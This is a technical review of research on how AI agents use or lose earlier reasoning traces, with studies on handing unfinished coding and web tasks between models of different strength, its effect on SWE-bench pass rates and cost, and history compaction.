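
$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus (r_t, a_t) \oplus o_t,$$

where *r* is the reasoning at step *t*, *a* is the action that followed, *o* is the tool's output and ⊕ means "append". Deleting earlier reasoning takes *r* out of this formula and leaves the rest. MiniMax argues that the model would then have to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every step, and that small differences would add up.

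To test this, MiniMax stripped the reasoning from earlier turns before each call to M2. It reports that keeping the reasoning brought consistent gains on agent benchmarks, with the largest on long web searches and software engineering, but its account of the test gives no figures. The gains could also come from how MiniMax trained M2. The training runs alternated reasoning, actions and results, so a history without reasoning is in an unfamiliar format, which can lower performance even if the missing text was useless.

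That objection is weaker for Qwen3, whose template normally deletes the reasoning. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared keeping the earlier reasoning with deleting it on BFCL, a benchmark that scores whether a model calls the right software functions with the right arguments. In the multi-turn tests, keeping the reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3 to 5%. The researchers report a range of 2 to 5% for reasoning models.

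The gain is modest, and changing only the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. The researchers averaged over three seeds, which reduces that noise but doesn't remove it. Qwen3-4B also performs poorly on these tasks, scoring 22.7 even when it keeps its reasoning.

In the same study, the format of the dialogue had a larger effect. Some developers paste the whole dialogue, including reasoning and tool results, into a single user message, while others pass it on as separate turns in the model's own format. Both versions contain the same information, but three Qwen models scored about 6 to 8% higher with separate turns. Pasting an old conversation into a new chat is similar to using a single message, so an engineer who does this may get worse results than if she sent the same words through the API as separate turns.

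### Reasoning that exists nowhere else

A benchmark average can't show which reasoning mattered. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that reasoning is valuable while it is the only place a plan or conclusion exists. Once the agent has written the conclusion into a file, or a tool result confirms it, the reasoning behind it should be dispensable.

They tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. In one group of experiments, they continued a task from a fixed point, changed only the reasoning the agent could still read, and gave each outcome a rule score.

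| Reasoning still in the record | Rule score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

The latest reasoning was enough by itself, perhaps because an agent tends to restate what still matters as it works. When the latest trace was missing, including the older ones raised the score from 0.675 to 0.760.

In another experiment, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its reasoning from then on left the score unchanged at 0.759. Tool output can also substitute for the reasoning. The agent went straight to editing the file when an error message stayed in the record, but when the researchers hid the message, it ran another command and got the same error.

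In the debugging session, the timing of the handoff matters. Before the one-worker run, the suspicion about the temporary file exists only in the reasoning, so a successor that can't see the reasoning has to form the suspicion again. After the run, the transcript includes the command and its result, and a successor can tell from them what the predecessor was testing.

Wang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in ordinary runs. They marked points where a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and checked whether the agent later derived something again, reasoned at extra length or made a new plan. It did so in 67.3% of these cases, compared with 36.2% where the conclusion was already in a file, a tool result or some other lasting form. Some of this 31-point gap comes from differences between tasks, and within the same task the gap was 19.8 percentage points.

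The researchers could partly predict such rework. They had a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the record up to a given point, and they trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activations. On tasks it had not seen in training, the classifier scored 0.844, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The dataset was small (265 points from 31 tasks), but an operator could in principle use such a signal to decide which reasoning to keep before a handoff.

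The results on complete tasks seem to contradict all this. On 80 tasks from a benchmark of office, coding, security and web work, the agent's average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 and its token use fell by 63% when the researchers deleted all its past reasoning.

That gain may overstate the real improvement. The score on security tasks rose by 23 points and on web tasks by 10, while the coding score did not change. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the overall average by 5.3 points and the security score by 20. Such a small random deletion is very unlikely to have helped by removing harmful reasoning. An unusually poor run of the unmodified agent, or something peculiar to the security tasks, more likely explains much of the gain.

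The larger test supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues developed a method that removes the most predictable 80% of the blocks in each reasoning trace. Across 260 tasks, the average score rose from 69.9 to 71.8, but the entire gain came from security tasks, where the average rose by 22.9 points. Scores fell in all three other areas, by an average of about 4.4 points across their 200 tasks.

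Deleting reasoning also changed what the agent did next, and the size of the change had little relation to how much was deleted. Removing 10% of the reasoning tokens at random reduced the total input by 60.5%, removing 20% reduced it by 44%, and removing everything reduced it by 63.6%. Most of these savings must have come from the agent taking a different course, with fewer or shorter steps, rather than from the deleted text itself. Two runs of an unchanged agent would also have differed, so the deletions may not account for all of the difference. Even so, an agent with an edited record can reach a similar score by a route that its predecessor would not have taken.

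### Thinking again instead of remembering

A model that has lost its old reasoning can usually reason again. Mouseli and Moayedi built a task to measure how far this makes up for the loss. An agent manages three log files and a report in a small file system, and has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. After some of the agent's commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. To know which files are locked now, the agent has to start from the initial list and count each file's flips.

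The list, the announcements and all the agent's commands stay in the record in every version of the experiment. Only the reasoning varies. The agent either reasons before each command or issues the command directly, and its earlier reasoning either stays or goes. The outcome is the violation rate *V*, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one. From this the researchers calculate two effects:

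$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{direct, none kept}) - V(\text{reasons, none kept}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasons, none kept}) - V(\text{reasons, all kept}).$$

Without any reasoning, the Qwen3-8B agent broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts. With fresh reasoning at each step, the rate was about 2%, whether or not the old reasoning was kept. Generating reasoning reduced the rate by 20.9 percentage points (Δ_gen), while retaining it had an effect of 0.5 points (Δ_ret), which is compatible with zero. Each version was tested over 500 episodes of up to eight turns. The effects for Qwen3.5-9B were in the same order, but with less certainty.

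Old reasoning helped in two situations. The first was when an agent had to act without thinking. The researchers took 400 saved decision points for each model and asked for the next command directly. With the earlier reasoning in the record, violations fell from 5.25 to 1.25 per hundred decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the drop came from the agents attempting less. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved log files 24 times when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 times when it had no old reasoning but could think before acting.

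Longer episodes were the other case in which keeping the earlier reasoning helped. With sixteen turns and seven flips, Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 4.6% with fresh reasoning alone and 1.7% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. A long episode has more flips to count, and a model that starts from its last conclusion has fewer chances to miscount.

Earlier conclusions can also be out of date. The researchers looked for moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced one more flip, which locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act directly, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the record, but in only 10 without them. When it reasoned afresh, it responded to the new event much more often, but still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had been flipped before, and the model reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

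In a rerun, numbering the announcements and adding a sentence to explain that each was a separate event reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75 when the model could reason. The numbering had no clear effect when Qwen3-8B couldn't reason, and made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

Supplying the right facts didn't replace reasoning either. In another test, the researchers left the reasoning empty and added an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The agent still did worse than it did with its own reasoning. For a model that will act at once, handoff notes with a correct list of facts may not be enough, because the model may still have to work out how to apply them to the next step.

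### Why both results can hold

Mouseli and Moayedi's agents could recover everything they lost, because the record always contained the initial list and every flip. A model that could think again needed only a short calculation to recover its place. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-point experiments, removing the reasoning lowered the score only when the code was not yet on disk, which suggests that the reasoning held conclusions the rest of the record did not. The gains that MiniMax and Liu, Qian and colleagues report may fall between these two cases. Their tasks run over many steps, and even if all the evidence is in the record, going through it again takes effort and allows new mistakes.

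Whether the record includes the earlier reasoning therefore matters less than whether the plans and conclusions the successor needs exist elsewhere, in a file, a message or a tool result, and whether the successor is allowed to reason before it acts. If it has all the evidence and can reason, the old reasoning is mostly a convenience. But if a decision existed only in the old reasoning, the successor may not reach it again by reasoning afresh.

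This is especially true of plans. Anyone who counts correctly will agree on whether a lock is open or closed, but the debugging session has no single answer. A successor that reads the same logs might also suspect the temporary file, but decide to give each worker its own file instead of running the export with one worker. That test could be just as good, and a benchmark would score it the same. But it would differ from what the predecessor was about to do, and it might duplicate or undo something the predecessor had prepared.

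The evidence is thin because nearly all these experiments measure success. One exception is Wang and colleagues' test with the hidden error message, which compares the agent's next action with and without part of the record. The flip experiments also compare next actions, but they measure whether those actions are safe, not whether the model would have chosen them with its old reasoning.

All four studies also used the same model before and after the deletion. A different successor has different weights, so it can't be expected to recreate the same reasoning on its own. An explicit trace might therefore be more valuable to it, but might also be harder to use because another model wrote it.

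### Giving one model's reasoning to another

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven open models. Three stronger models (the largest was GPT-OSS-20B) served as predecessors and four weaker ones as successors. Each predecessor solved a problem and recorded its reasoning in a trace. The researchers cut the trace into ten roughly equal pieces and gave a successor the same problem with none of the trace, then with the first piece, the first two, and so on up to all ten.

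The successor worked in one of two modes:

- In force-answer mode, the researchers closed the trace where it stopped, and the successor had to answer at once.
- In free-generation mode, they left the trace open, so the successor could go on reasoning before it answered.

With the complete trace, successors came close to the predecessor's accuracy. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the predecessors solved between 70% and 84% of the problems, and the successors solved between 16% and 46% by themselves. Given a full trace, the successors scored within 0.17 percentage points of the predecessor on average. The gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, which has logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from clues.

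The successor may do so well with the complete trace simply because the trace contains the answer and the successor copies it. To check, Cheng and colleagues compared where the correct answer first appeared in each trace with the point at which the successor first got the problem right. They counted only cases in which the predecessor was right and the successor succeeded at some point.

For AIME in force-answer mode, copying explains nearly all of the results. In 94.5% of cases, the successor's first correct answer came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. As the trace grew, all four successors improved at almost the same rate despite considerable differences in ability, as one would expect if they were copying the answer.

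When the successors could continue reasoning, the pattern reversed. In 88.1% of cases, the first correct answer came before the predecessor had stated it. Some of these were problems that the successor could have solved without help. The researchers therefore singled out 494 partial traces that led a successor to the right answer before that answer had appeared, on problems it couldn't solve alone. They had a language model sort these by the kind of help they contained:

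- 235 introduced an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases.
- 234 contained concrete intermediate results.
- 25 were mixed or unclear.

The researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 42, so the even split is approximate. The split still shows that a successor can use a direction as well as finished steps. In the debugging session, "two workers may be writing to the same file" would be a direction, and a list of the nights when both workers ran would be a finished step.

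The other two benchmarks show why a single figure for transfer would mislead. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers in force-answer mode came before the trace had stated the answer. The successors differed before they had seen any of the trace, so much of their success reflects prior knowledge. On ZebraLogic, an answer is a grid of many entries. In force-answer mode, the trace contained an average of 82.8% of those entries when successors first succeeded. When they could continue reasoning, the average was 37.7%.

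Cheng and colleagues also asked how an operator could tell that a partial trace is sufficient without knowing the right answer. They tried stopping the predecessor as soon as several successors agreed, but brief agreement was unreliable. On AIME in force-answer mode, stopping when two successors first gave the same answer used half the trace and lowered accuracy by 27 points. Waiting until four successors agreed at two consecutive points used 82% of the trace and did not lower accuracy. Models that have read the same text can easily share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among models that worked independently.

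### How much of a trace is enough?

Traces don't become steadily more useful as they grow. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this with a quantity that they call potential:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};\, x) = P\big(y = y^* \mid c_{<t},\, x\big).$$

Here *x* is the problem, *c* is the trace up to token *t*, and *y*\* is the right answer. The potential is the chance that a model continuing from that point will reach the right answer. The researchers estimated it by having the model continue from that point 128 times and counting how often it succeeded.

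Potential often jumped after a single good idea and dropped sharply when a model followed an approach that led nowhere. Even among correct traces on AIME problems from 2024, 41% of those from the small Qwen3-0.6B and 18% of those from Qwen3-32B contained such a detour. The predecessor recovered in each of these cases, but a fresh continuation from the middle of the detour was less likely to succeed than one from before it. A successor that takes over mid-detour may therefore do worse than one that received less of the trace.

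Bachmann and colleagues then gave partial traces to weaker models. Qwen3-0.6B received traces from the larger Qwen3-32B and, in a separate test, from GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in a noticeably different style. As little as 20% of a trace clearly improved the small model's results, including on problems it had not solved before. Traces from the same model family helped more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also worked. This early in a trace, the gain probably comes from guidance, as in Cheng and colleagues' free-generation mode, though a correct answer can occasionally appear this early too.

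Another test gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which aren't reasoning models, parts of the solution that the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote after it had finished thinking. This also improved their results, which is encouraging for handoffs where the trace is hidden and only the visible answer remains. But a finished solution isn't equivalent to a reasoning trace. A model writes the solution after working out the answer, so even the first fifth leaves out the dead ends. A predecessor that stops halfway through a task has no such solution to hand over.

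In both studies, reasoning passed from stronger models to weaker ones. Cheng and colleagues chose this direction because it could save money, while Bachmann and colleagues wanted to see whether correct steps from a stronger model would help a weaker one that was stuck. Anthropic's restrictions apply to the same direction. An operator who moves work from a cheap model to an expensive one would be passing reasoning the other way, and a strong successor may gain little from a weak predecessor's trace. The problems were also self-contained, with one correct answer and no files or tools. When a successor continued from a partial trace and got the answer right, the accuracy figures don't show whether it followed the predecessor's approach or abandoned it.

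### Inheriting a mistake

Traces can carry errors as well as ideas. When successors given a full trace match the predecessor's accuracy almost exactly, the most likely reason is that they adopt its answers, right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues caution that passing on reasoning could spread misleading arguments to weaker models.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested something close to this within a single model. They replaced the model's reasoning for its next command with reasoning it had written for a history in which one file's lock was different. The model acted on the inserted reasoning even though the record contradicted that reasoning. Qwen3-8B did so even when that file's lock had been flipped in the meantime.

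The inserted text appeared where the model's own current reasoning would normally go, so the effect may be weaker for reasoning that is further back in a transcript or labeled as another model's. In the debugging session, though, a successor could face the same kind of conflict. Suppose again that the slow-query log omits shorter queries. The trace that rules out the database then rests on a false assumption, and the setting that disproves it may be in a file the agent has already opened. A successor without the trace might check the database again, whereas one that receives it has a confident argument for leaving the database alone. The successor with the trace is more likely to catch the error if it can reason about the evidence before it acts.

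## What happens when one agent takes over another's unfinished work?

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers cannot pass on their understanding of a program through documents alone. His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. A second team set out to extend it, with the annotated source code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first team. In several major cases, the second team proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they could have used instead. The first team saw the problem instantly. About ten years later, after other programmers had maintained the extended compiler without that advice, the original structure was still visible but had become useless. Naur said the first team had a theory of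 the program, meaning that they could explain how it related to the world, justify each part, and recognise how a new demand resembled something the program already did. He thought that rebuilding such a theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old program and solve the problem again. His evidence was experience with two large projects, and nobody could rerun those handoffs with different documents, as researchers can with agents.

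### Four ways to take over a repair

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent during a coding task, froze the files, and had other agents finish the job with different amounts of information about what had happened. They call the extra work a successor does because of missing information "handoff debt".

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source projects, each with tests, hidden from the agent, that determine whether its fix works. KC and Budathoki chose 75 that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The open model Qwen3.6-27B started every task. The researchers interrupted each run after its first edit to the source code, and again after the first test or build result that followed an edit. In 31 of the runs, a test failed and Qwen then edited the code again, which gave a third interruption point. There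 were 181 interruption points in all.

At each point, the successor received the original task and the files as Qwen had left them. What else it received varied:

- nothing (files only);
- the transcript up to the interruption;
- a summary in free prose, written by Qwen;
- a structured note with fixed fields, partly written by Qwen.

The successors were a fresh session of Qwen and two other open models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. All three had instructions to treat any information from the previous agent as historical notes rather than the truth, and to check important claims against the files. The table gives the median number of events per takeover (an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool) and the share of takeovers that ended with working code.

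| Successor | Measure | Files only | Transcript | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

With any of the three records, the successor needed 20 to 59% fewer events and read 42 to 63% fewer tokens in total. The transcript made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but it still cut total tokens read by at least half because the successor explored much less afterwards. These totals exclude the work of writing the summaries and notes.

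The savings look reliable. KC and Budathoki reran 40 of the points three times each, with Qwen as successor, and found 43 to 59% fewer events. They also had Gemma and Devstral start the tasks, and the transcript lowered the median number of events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor.

Gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. The transcript helped all three successors, but the gains from summaries and notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. The researchers ran nine such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction (dividing the 5% threshold by nine), only Devstral's three gains would remain significant. The 181 points also come from only 75 tasks, so they provide less information than 181 separate tasks would.

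The summary helped Devstral mostly by keeping it from breaking finished work, while the transcript also helped it complete unfinished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the inherited code already passed the official tests, so Devstral only had to leave it working. It broke the code in 14 of these cases with files only and in one with the summary. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional takeovers it solved with a summary. At the 110 points where the code still needed work, Devstral finished 15 with files only, 18 with the summary and 27 with the transcript. Gemma finished slightly fewer of these unfinished tasks with a summary or note than with files only.

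### After a failed test

Takeovers took the most work when the interruption came after a failed test and a first attempt to respond to it. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events at that point, compared with 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first test result. Devstral needed 191, compared with about 170 at the other points. The history shows which test failed and why the predecessor changed the code. The files contain the change but not the reason, so a successor without the history has to run the tests again, find the failure and work out whether the edit was meant to fix it.

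Harder tasks probably account for some of the extra cost, since an agent whose tests fail is more likely to be working on a difficult problem. When given only the files, Qwen solved 35.5% of takeovers from these points and 48 to 49% from the others. Adding the transcript raised the solved rate from these points by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. However, each successor had only 31 such takeovers, so the gains amount to four and six more solved.

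### What the structured note contains

KC and Budathoki divided the note into fields that software can fill from the logs and fields that need a model's judgement.

| Filled by software | Filled by the predecessor's model |
|---|---|
| Whether and which source files changed | Its understanding of the problem |
| Other files left behind, such as scratch scripts | Work completed |
| The last test command | Evidence observed |
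| The outcome of testing since the last edit, with the evidence | Failures and error messages |
| A label for whether the task still needs work | Remaining uncertainty |
| | What may need to be undone |
| | Recommended next action |

Several of the fields on the right record working understanding. In the debugging session, the suspicion about the temporary file would belong under remaining uncertainty, and the one-worker run under recommended next action. No field is for options the predecessor has ruled out, so the clean slow-query log might end up under evidence without the conclusion drawn from it. The model also filled in its fields in a separate call, from the task, the event log, command outputs and the files, so the note could not include a suspicion that was never logged.

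In individual cases, much can depend on a single detail. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. The note named the bug and the relevant test, and stated what was doubtful about the partial fix. In another Sphinx task, only the successor with the transcript succeeded. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, successors with the transcript or the free summary succeeded, but the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests, and the successor that received it failed.

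### Handing work to a stronger or weaker model

None of these successors was clearly stronger than Qwen. In practice, people often switch to a stronger model when a cheap one gets stuck, or to a weaker one when the hard part seems finished. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with two pairs of commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Haiku and Luna are the cheaper, weaker models.

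The researchers used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They based the switch point on how long the first model's runs last when it works alone, rather than on a fixed step number, because Haiku takes far more steps than Opus and hard tasks take more than easy ones. On medium tasks, for instance, a quarter of Haiku's solo runs have ended by step 51, so that step is its 25th-percentile switch point. The researchers used seven percentiles from the 5th to the 50th, and counted only tasks on which the first model was still working at the switch.

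The successor always kept the edited files. In addition, it received the full transcript, a summary written by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself after reading the transcript, or only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in place. Ganz and colleagues measured the result as quality recovery:

$$\text{quality recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}}.$$

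Here *R* is the percentage of tasks solved with the handoff, and the other two terms are the percentages that the weak and strong models solve alone. A value of 0 means the result was no better than with the weak model alone, and 100 means it was as good as with the strong model alone. Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks and Opus alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full transcript, the two solved 69.2%, so the formula gives (69.2 − 60.7) / (79.2 − 60.7), or 46%. The reported value is 47% because the researchers calculated it at each switch point and averaged the results.

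| What the successor received besides the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the predecessor | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the successor | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing more | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Strong models that took over from weak ones did best without the earlier transcript, while weak models that took over from strong ones did worst without it. Sol recovered 36% of the quality gap with Luna's transcript and 84% without it, while Luna recovered 79% with Sol's transcript and 53% without it. Dropping the transcript raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points for Opus and 12.2 for Sol, and lowered it by 4.7 for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna. All four differences are larger than variation between tasks would readily explain. The differences between the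 two kinds of summary are less consistent, and Ganz and colleagues draw no general conclusion about who should write the summary.

The size of these effects depended on when the switch happened. When Opus took over with the transcript, it recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points but only 39% at the four later ones. Haiku's recovery rose from 35% to 61% as Opus did more of the work before handing over. Luna's recovery barely changed, perhaps because Sol had already done much of the work by the earliest switch points.

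### Starting again

Naur's advice to start afresh has a counterpart in this study. Ganz and colleagues calculated what would happen if the user discarded both the transcript and the edits at the switch point and gave the original task to the strong model. They took the result and cost of the strong model's solo run and added the cost of the weak model's abandoned steps, rather than running this case separately.

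For Claude, restarting solved more tasks than continuing from the full transcript (79.2% versus 69.2%) and cost less on average ($0.90 versus $1.61). Even letting Haiku finish and then running Opus from the beginning would have cost only $1.12. For GPT, restarting also solved more tasks than continuing (83.7% versus 67.5%) but cost more ($0.51 versus $0.36).

These figures also roughly separate the harm done by the edits from the harm done by the transcript. Opus solved 79.2% from a clean start, 72.4% with Haiku's edits, and 69.2% with the edits and the transcript. The figures for Sol are 83.7%, 79.7% and 67.5%. Most of Opus's loss therefore came with the edits, while most of Sol's came when the transcript was added.

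In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a task for a few steps, and a small trained model reads that partial run to predict whether the cheap model will succeed. If success looks unlikely, an expensive model starts the task over without seeing the partial run. Son and colleagues justify the restart by saying that a weak model's reasoning "has been seen to bias" the strong one toward the same mistakes. They give no data for this, but the results for Opus and Sol support it. On 100 tasks held back from training, their method saved more money for a given success rate than methods that read only the task description. The first few steps of a failing attempt may therefore help show how hard a task is, even if the next model is better off not seeing them.

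### Where the cost comes from

After a handoff from Haiku, Opus took about as many steps with Haiku's transcript as with Haiku's summary, but each step cost 2.2 times as much with the transcript. For Sol, each step cost 1.6 times as much. Even with caching, a strong successor rereads the transcript at each step, and this is billed at the successor's higher price. Haiku's transcripts are also long because it averages 80 steps on these tasks when working alone, compared with 31 for Opus.

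In the other direction, the extra cost came from extra steps, since each step cost about the same. Without the transcript or a summary, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's. This fits KC and Budathoki's finding that a successor with only the files has to rediscover what its predecessor knew.

Whether a switch saves money depends heavily on the price gap between the two models. Ganz and colleagues measure this with cost-savings retention, the share of the weak model's price advantage that remains after a switch. It is 100% if the run costs as much as the weak model alone, 0% if it costs as much as the strong one, and negative if it costs more. A solo run by Opus costs about twice as much as one by Haiku ($0.72 and $0.40), which leaves little to save. Continuing Haiku's full transcript with Opus cost more than twice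 as much as using Opus from the start, for a retention of −285%. Sol costs about eight times as much as Luna, so continuing Luna's full transcript with Sol still kept 26% of the savings.

Switching to a cheaper model saved a good deal of money with Claude, where Haiku kept 80% of its price advantage when it finished Opus's work. Luna kept only 14% when it took over from Sol, because Sol had already done most of the expensive work. On the hardest tasks, switching from Haiku to Opus could also save money if Opus did not receive the full transcript, but that result is based on about 24 tasks at each switch point.

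### Web searches and requests in pieces

A bug report gives the whole assignment at the start, and a coding agent leaves edits behind. Ganz and colleagues also tried full-transcript handoffs on two kinds of work that differ in these respects.

The first was BrowseComp, a collection of difficult questions whose answers an agent must piece together from the web. On 200 of them, Sol recovered 95.8% of the quality gap when it took over from Luna, compared with 36% on the coding tasks. A web page that Luna has found remains useful even if Luna misread it, and there is no half-finished code to repair. But the transcript saved Sol little work. Sol needed an average of 30.4 steps after the handoff and 33.4 when it started from scratch, and continuing cost more than restarting. Luna, taking over from Sol, recovered 56.7% of the gap and kept 76.8% of its price advantage.

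For the other test, the researchers reused tasks from Laban and colleagues' study of conversations in which the user reveals an instruction piece by piece. Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku, while Haiku recovered only 31% when it took over from Opus. These tasks can't be solved until the last piece arrives, so the successor is the first model to see the complete request, and it helps if that model is the stronger one. In programming, Opus recovered 85 to 89% of the gap when it took over early or halfway, but 56% when it wrote only the final reply. By then Haiku had written all the earlier versions of the code, so the drop is consistent with the finding that early guesses mislead later replies.

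These tests are evidence against a general rule that a strong successor should not see a weak predecessor's transcript. In the conversations, dropping the transcript would also have deleted most of the user's requirements. The coding tasks avoid this problem because the original bug report contains everything the user wants. If the engineer in the debugging session had mentioned the ban on `settings.yaml` only in her third message, a successor with just the original task and the files would not know about it.

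### Why the two coding studies seem to disagree

Receiving the transcript gave every successor its best or nearly best result in *Handoff Debt*, but gave strong successors their worst in *The Handoff Tax*. Relative strength explains part of this difference, because a successor that is no better than its predecessor has more to gain from the predecessor's conclusions and less to lose by adopting them. Among the successors KC and Budathoki tested, Devstral had the lowest solved rate when it received only the files, and it gained the most from Qwen's transcript. Luna similarly gained from Sol's.

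An older experiment suggests that another model's history isn't harmful in itself. A post on the SWE-bench website (SWE-bench, 2025) described an agent that switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at every step, with one shared history. The two models were about equally good at these tasks. When the agent strictly alternated between them instead of switching at random, it solved 333 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, more than either model solved alone. When the paired models were further apart in strength, the pair generally scored between the stronger and the weaker model, though SWE-bench tested those pairs on only 50 tasks.

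The studies also presented the transcript differently. KC and Budathoki put it in the prompt as another agent's history, with an instruction to verify it. In their full-transcript condition, Ganz and colleagues did not tell Opus that the model had changed, and Haiku's messages appeared where Opus's own would normally be. When they told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its quality recovery rose from 48% to 55%. Recovery on the same tasks was 64% when Opus received only the files.

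This also affects the main comparison, because the files-only condition always mentioned a previous agent as well as dropping the transcript. For Claude, the announcement might account for nearly half of the apparent benefit of dropping the transcript. The researchers did not test the announcement's effect on GPT, where the benefit was much larger. The announcement asked the successor to continue but did not ask it to check anything. Neither study has tested a strong successor that receives a weak model's full transcript with a clear instruction to verify it.

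Sol takes 17 steps on average when it works alone. When it took over after about 10 steps by Luna, it took another 15 with only the files, but just 7 with the transcript. KC and Budathoki measured the same kind of saving, but here it came with a much lower solved rate, probably because Sol accepted Luna's diagnosis and skipped investigation it would otherwise have done. Opus took about 27 further steps either way, so the averages don't explain why it also did worse with the transcript.

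In the debugging session, it therefore matters whether the successor is stronger or weaker than its predecessor. If the predecessor wrongly ruled out the database, a stronger successor may be more likely to find the fault without the transcript than with it. A weaker successor might never find the fault on its own, and without the transcript it would also lose whatever the predecessor got right.

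### What the pass rates leave open

Both coding studies ran most conditions once per task. Ganz and colleagues' error estimates cover differences between tasks but not variation between repeated runs of the same task by the same agent. KC and Budathoki's reruns cover this variation for effort, but they don't report solved rates for the reruns.

It is also unclear how much of the predecessor's reasoning the successor received in the coding tests. Ganz and colleagues say the full transcript included that reasoning, but they don't specify whether they mean visible explanations, hidden reasoning traces or both. They left hidden reasoning out of the conversations that revealed a request in pieces, but passed reasoning items on in the web searches. Sol did well as a successor in both, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the value of the reasoning.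 A test that varied only the reasoning could show how much it helps.

The pass rates also don't show whether Opus followed Haiku's plan or deleted Haiku's edits. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. They had six models take over 739 synthetic tasks from GPT-5 and checked whether each successor kept to what had already been settled. In one type of task, the predecessor has updated the delivery address of an order, and the checks cover whether the successor reports that the update is done and whether it needlessly repeats it.

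Each successor received the full history, only its most recent part, or a structured record as long as that part, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the full history. All six successors did best with the full history. GPT-5.4 passed 94.5% of the checks with the full history, 92.8% with the structured record and 89.7% with the recent part. The record beat the recent part for every model except Kimi K2, which averaged 79.5% with the record and 82.8% with the recent part. This comparison may favour the record, because the researchers selected tasks that depended on earlier information, which the recent part often lacked.

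GPT-5.4 is a later model than GPT-5 but still benefited from the whole history. The checks covered decisions and completed actions that the history recorded correctly, so it had no mistaken diagnosis to adopt. Even then, it missed at least one check in 42% of the tasks. Li, Maeda and colleagues did not test whether successors would have chosen the same next step as GPT-5 where nothing had been decided.

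## Does an agent perform worse after its history has been summarised?

Many handoffs happen mid-run, when compaction replaces a long history with a summary and the same model continues from it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and other coding agents mostly handle long histories this way. The user may not notice, because the model's name, the files and the task stay the same.

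### How compaction works

Products differ in the details, but the procedure has four steps.

1. The history reaches a limit, or the developer asks for a summary. Coding agents usually compact when the window is 90 to 95% full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes both options: developers can send a request whenever they like, or set a number of input tokens at which the server starts by itself. In an earlier edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Compaction*, that number is 150,000 by default and can't be lower than 50,000.
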